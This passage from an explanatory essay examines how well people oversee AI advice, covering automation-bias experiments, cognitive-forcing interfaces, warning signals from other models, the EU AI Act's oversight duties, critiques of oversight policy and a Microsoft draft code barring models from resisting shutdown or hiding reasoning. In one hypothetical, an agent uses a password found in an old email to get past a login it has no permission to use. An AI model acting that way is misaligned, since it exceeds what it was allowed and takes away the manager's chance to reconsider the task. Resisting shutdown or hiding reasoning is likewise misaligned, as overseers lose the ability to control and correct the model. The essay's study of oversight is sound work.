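| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people did more than three times as well with the designs that made them think, though still much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the designs made no significant difference. People seem to have rejected slightly more good advice as well as more bad advice, although the five-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance.

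If that gap is real, the value of these designs depends on how often the AI is wrong. They raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by five when it is right, so they break even when it is wrong about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about four points. A hospital might accept this if the AI's rare errors were deadly and the extra mistakes were harmless, but it would not be worthwhile for low-stakes decisions.

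The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. A button, which takes the user almost no time or effort, may therefore work about as well as a 30-second wait, but a larger experiment would be needed to tell.

When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and preferred least. The average difference in preference was small. Asked on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the designs that made them think 3.62 and the immediate suggestions 3.78, which was not a significant difference. The difference was significant among people who said they enjoy mental effort, who also gained the most from the designs that made them think. If a company let its staff vote on the software, they would probably reject the designs that help them most when the AI is wrong.

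The same problem affects explanations. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had people judge whether meals were high in fat. Some of the AI's explanations showed similar meals, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised. People caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Todd and Benbasat's approach of making a good strategy easier to follow avoids some of this resistance because users don't have to do extra work.

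Buçinca and colleagues suggest making people think first only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The software would need to predict which cases those are.

### Asking other models for a warning

One way to find the doubtful cases is to ask other AI models. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues found that physicians did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. In 2026 they ran a randomised trial with 72 physicians and six cases, planting errors in three. It included a safeguard that showed physicians the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded warning signal from three other models.

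The coloured signal can help a doctor decide which answers to doubt, whereas a benchmark score, which is the same for every case, can only make her more or less cautious in general. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the signal turns red for 70 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. A doctor who checks only the 160 red answers has a good chance of catching most of the errors and can skip the other 840.

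But the signal is another automated output for her to trust. The other 30 errors are now among 840 answers that seem to have passed checks by several models, so she has less reason than before to look at them. Models that learned from similar text may also make similar mistakes, in which case the errors that get through will be the ones the models share. Planted errors can't test this well, because three other models may easily detect a researcher's deliberate mistake even if they would have shared a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself.

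### Putting two opinions side by side

In a trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, Everett and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more of a partner in diagnosis. The model produced a table comparing the doctor's assessment with its own, with a short criticism of each diagnosis, and doctors could then question the model about the comparison.

When doctors answered first and then saw the model's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of this improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case, because the trial used their own first answers to measure how well they did with ordinary resources.

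Doctors who saw the model's opinion first did 8.9 points better on those same decisions than doctors who committed to their own answer first. They also took about ten and a half minutes per case rather than eleven and a half, though that difference was not significant. The better scores agree with the trial in which an early list of diagnoses helped GPs, and seem to count against deciding first. The quality of the advice probably explains much of the improvement. GPT-4 did very well on these cases, so doctors usually benefited from being drawn towards its opinion. The nutrition AI would have drawn them towards a wrong answer a quarter of the time.

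Having doctors decide first also caused a problem that older software didn't have. The doctors pasted their own answers into the model along with the case. The model had instructions to disregard those answers while forming its opinion, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model went first. A doctor may take this agreement as independent confirmation when the model is partly repeating her. Software could prevent this by withholding her answer until the model has given its own.

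Nearly all the doctors said the model's recommendations had made them more confident. Its errors were sometimes small enough to miss. For example, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever, an error that one doctor noticed and corrected.

### A legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

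These duties cover several kinds of decision that people once made with simpler tools, including decisions about consumer credit. European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing from October 2026, says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the first date was postponed by 16 months but the oversight duties stayed the same.

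The delay was partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards behind the rules. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Developers therefore have little official detail on what counts as effective oversight.

Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, since training about it did not reduce omission errors among Skitka's students. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately. This could work better than Skitka's pairs of students, who shared one task.

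Ben Green thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who reviews the output. That person may then take the blame for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

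Green would instead require the agency to justify the system before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

A poor reviewer may still be better than none. In the nutrition experiment, people who had time to think corrected some of the AI's errors, and Virginia's judges gave young defendants some protection. These results are a good reason to keep a reviewer who corrects more errors than she introduces. They don't address Green's worry that having a reviewer may lead a government to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected.

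In 2023, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepted that human overseers are often unreliable but thought institutions could be designed to compensate. He distinguished people whose own decision is a necessary part of the process from people who step in to correct the AI's decisions, since the two need different kinds of help. He also wanted rules based on some distrust of overseers, so that somebody checks them too.

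Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, records whether the screener notices, and then notifies the screener that the image was fake. A hospital or government office could similarly plant errors in a tool's advice and count how many its reviewers catch, as long as it removed the errors before anyone acted on them. This would take up reviewers' time, but it would provide the evidence Green asks for, which a signed statement that a person reviewed each case would not.

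Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI are excessive and that the 2026 changes mainly bought time. She and Green could both be right, because a duty can be expensive for companies and still fail to protect anyone.

### A model that has to fail the task

Overseers have less to catch if the AI stops by itself when it reaches a limit. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that bars its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

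For example, an office manager asks an agent to compile last year's spending by supplier, but one supplier's records are behind a login the agent has no permission to use. The agent might find the password in an old email and finish the report. Under the code, it should return the incomplete report and say what is missing. The manager can then request access, do without those records, or decide that the report isn't worth the trouble.

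This rule doesn't depend on the manager noticing anything wrong, which is a considerable advantage over the other remedies. It also gives her a chance to reconsider the task, which she wouldn't get if the agent quietly found a workaround. The drawback is that more tasks go unfinished, and a customer may prefer a competitor's agent that always finishes the job.

The code has not yet had a practical test. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it was published, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Writing down a rule doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Even a model that followed it perfectly could work towards a badly chosen objective, as the hospital software did when it used cost as a stand-in for health without breaking any rule of this kind.

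### Help with choosing the goal

The experiments on deciding first and on second opinions all used tasks with right or wrong answers, so they can show that a remedy helps people catch errors, but not that it helps them choose or revise their goals. Choosing or revising goals may need different remedies from catching errors. In the writing experiments, for instance, warning people about the assistant's bias did not help.

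Deciding first might still help here if people decided on their aims as well as their answers. A person could write down what she wants before consulting a tool and reread the note afterwards. Researchers who record people's opinions before a writing experiment could test something similar by showing participants their earlier answers afterwards and asking whether they could give a reason for any change. Some would probably stand by their new opinions, and may be right to do so.

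Critiques like ATTENDING's can also help users weigh their goals by showing what a plan gives up. An anaesthetist who reads that her plan protects the lungs at some risk to the heart has to consider which matters more for this patient. But the published case for ATTENDING is based on its potential advantages, and a study that counted errors would not measure whether doctors made such choices more thoughtfully.

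The best evidence comes from patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and websites for people facing a medical choice. An aid for early prostate cancer might describe surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, give the chances of incontinence and of the cancer spreading, and include questions about how much the patient would mind each. Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 studies of such aids for the Cochrane Library in 2024. People who used them knew more about their options and were more likely to choose in line with what they said mattered to them. The aids added only a minute or two to a consultation.

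This is encouraging, but these patients had an easier task than most people who set goals for AI. Doctors had already worked out the options and the main considerations, and each patient was choosing only for himself. The studies also judged his choice by the values he reported, which may depend on how the aid worded the question. A manager deciding what a new product is for has no list of options, and she has to reconcile her own aims with other people's. Decision aids give her a sensible procedure to copy, but the studies of them provide hardly any evidence that it would work for her.
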